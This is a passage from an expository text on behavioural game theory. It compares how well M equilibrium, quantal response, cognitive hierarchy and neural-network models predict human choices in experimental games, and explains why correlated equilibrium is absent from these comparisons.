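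The averages from the Bonn games allow a rough test. In the first game, M equilibrium allows Top up to 1/11 with Left between 1/2 and 10/11, or Top between 1/11 and 1/2 with Left up to 1/2. Players chose Top 8 per cent of the time and Left 69 per cent, which is in the first region. Average play is inside the predicted set in eight of the twelve games, and the sets cover about 18 per cent of the possibilities, so the hit rate minus the share covered is 67 − 18 = 49 points. One of the four misses is by less than half a percentage point. Another is the bonus version of the first game, where Row played Top often enough to make Right the better action for Column, but Column still played Left 56 per cent of the time. Regular quantal response equilibrium can't match these four averages exactly either. The test is a little harsh, because the average of several groups can fall outside a set of this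 shape even when each group is inside it.

Goeree and Louis ran experiments on games with one Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies, and several M equilibria. They reported that M equilibrium predicted both choices and stated beliefs well, and that players had coordination problems the other models did not predict. The clearest failure of M equilibrium is still in Goeree and García-Pola's game with the actions R, B and Y.

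### First-time play

People playing a game for the first time have no past play to sample and no impulses to balance. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared five families of models on first-time play from a wide range of experiments: quantal response equilibrium, noisy introspection, cognitive hierarchy, level-k, and level-k with noisy choices. The best simple model from this line of work is a cognitive hierarchy in which each level responds noisily to the mix of levels below it. It has two parameters, one for how far people reason and one for how precisely they choose.

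In 2019 Fudenberg and Liang used machine learning to find what such models missed. They trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games where it predicted correctly and the economic models did not, which led them to add a parameter to the best model. They then had people play new games that an algorithm had generated, and got even better predictions by using a decision tree to choose between two economic models for each game.

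Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, did this on a far larger scale. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player, and 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of them, in one role or the other, with a new opponent every time and no feedback. They trained a neural network to predict directly from the payoffs how often people chose each action, and used it to set the upper end of the completeness scale. They tested every model on games they had not used to fit it.

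Nash equilibrium was 22 per cent complete, compared with 82 per cent for a model in which players are risk-averse, choose noisily and assume that their opponent picks at random.

Zhu and colleagues left out every game without an equilibrium in pure strategies, such as matching pennies, so the 22 per cent doesn't measure whether people mix in the right proportions. When a game's only equilibrium is pure, Nash equilibrium predicts that everybody will choose the same action. If 70 per cent do, its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, while predicting a 50-50 split gives an error of 0.2² = 0.04. Nash equilibrium could thus predict the majority's choice in every game and still score below guessing. Some of the gap between 22 and 82 per cent must therefore come from allowing people to err.

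Zhu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by letting the amount of noise vary from game to game. Their model, in which players reason two steps and a neural network sets the noise for each game, was 96 per cent complete. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised this only to 97 per cent. The estimated precision averaged 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from others, so people acted as if their opponents were much more erratic than themselves.

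Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that predict how noisy its players' choices will be, such as the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach equilibrium, how hard the payoffs are to compare, how widely they vary and how unequal they are. They combined the features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In more complex games, people took longer (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choice (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they are a first step towards explaining errors, which Rubinstein complained that the logit formula doesn't do. They also suggest that no single λ has worked across games because choices are noisier in more complex ones.

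### Whether the network has learned to reason

A neural network that predicts behaviour accurately may not reveal how people think. GameNet, which Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2016, uses a neural network to model level-0 players and adds higher levels that respond to it. It predicted best without the higher levels, which seemed to show that people don't reason about their opponents at all.

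d’Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, found a different explanation. They proved that GameNet's supposedly naive part can do strategic reasoning by itself. With suitable settings, it finds the action that could give the opponent their largest prize and calculates a noisy best response to it. Extra levels were redundant because the network had already absorbed them.

ElementaryNet combines the two players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number, such as their sum or difference, before a network receives them. Several networks can use different combinations, and their predictions are then averaged, but none of them can model the opponent's preferences and then choose a response. With higher levels of reasoning added, ElementaryNet predicted behaviour as well as GameNet, and without them it did significantly worse, which is good evidence that people reason about their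 opponents. The level-0 model matters too, since predictions got worse when level-0 players could consider only their own payoffs.

Other researchers are now using machine learning to look for situations that the theories predict badly. *Machine Learning as a Tool to Detect and Validate Anomalous 2x2 Games*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry dated April to July 2026, is intended to generate games in which the standard models fail.

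### Why correlated equilibrium is missing

None of these comparisons includes correlated equilibrium. In the Bonn games it would have tied with Nash equilibrium for last place. Those games have the same structure of best responses as the 320 game, so the Nash equilibrium of each is also its only correlated equilibrium.

In games with more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, the design of the experiments removes any advantage correlated equilibrium might have in predicting behaviour. Strangers who are paired at random, meet once and receive no signal have no shared information on which to base their choices. Across many such pairs, the frequency of each outcome is therefore close to the product of the two sides' separate action frequencies, and correlated equilibrium adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. Most of these data sets are also scored on how often each side chose each action,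 which would hide any correlation.

A fair comparison would need fixed partners or a common signal, records of joint outcomes, and a measure that can score set-valued predictions, like the one used for M equilibrium. The concepts that predicted best in other comparisons could do badly in this one. In the 3×3 game that Friedman and colleagues ran, mixing evenly is a logit equilibrium at every λ, but it predicts diagonal outcomes far more often than they occurred. Noisier choices can't explain the difference, because quantal response equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, assumes that players choose independently.
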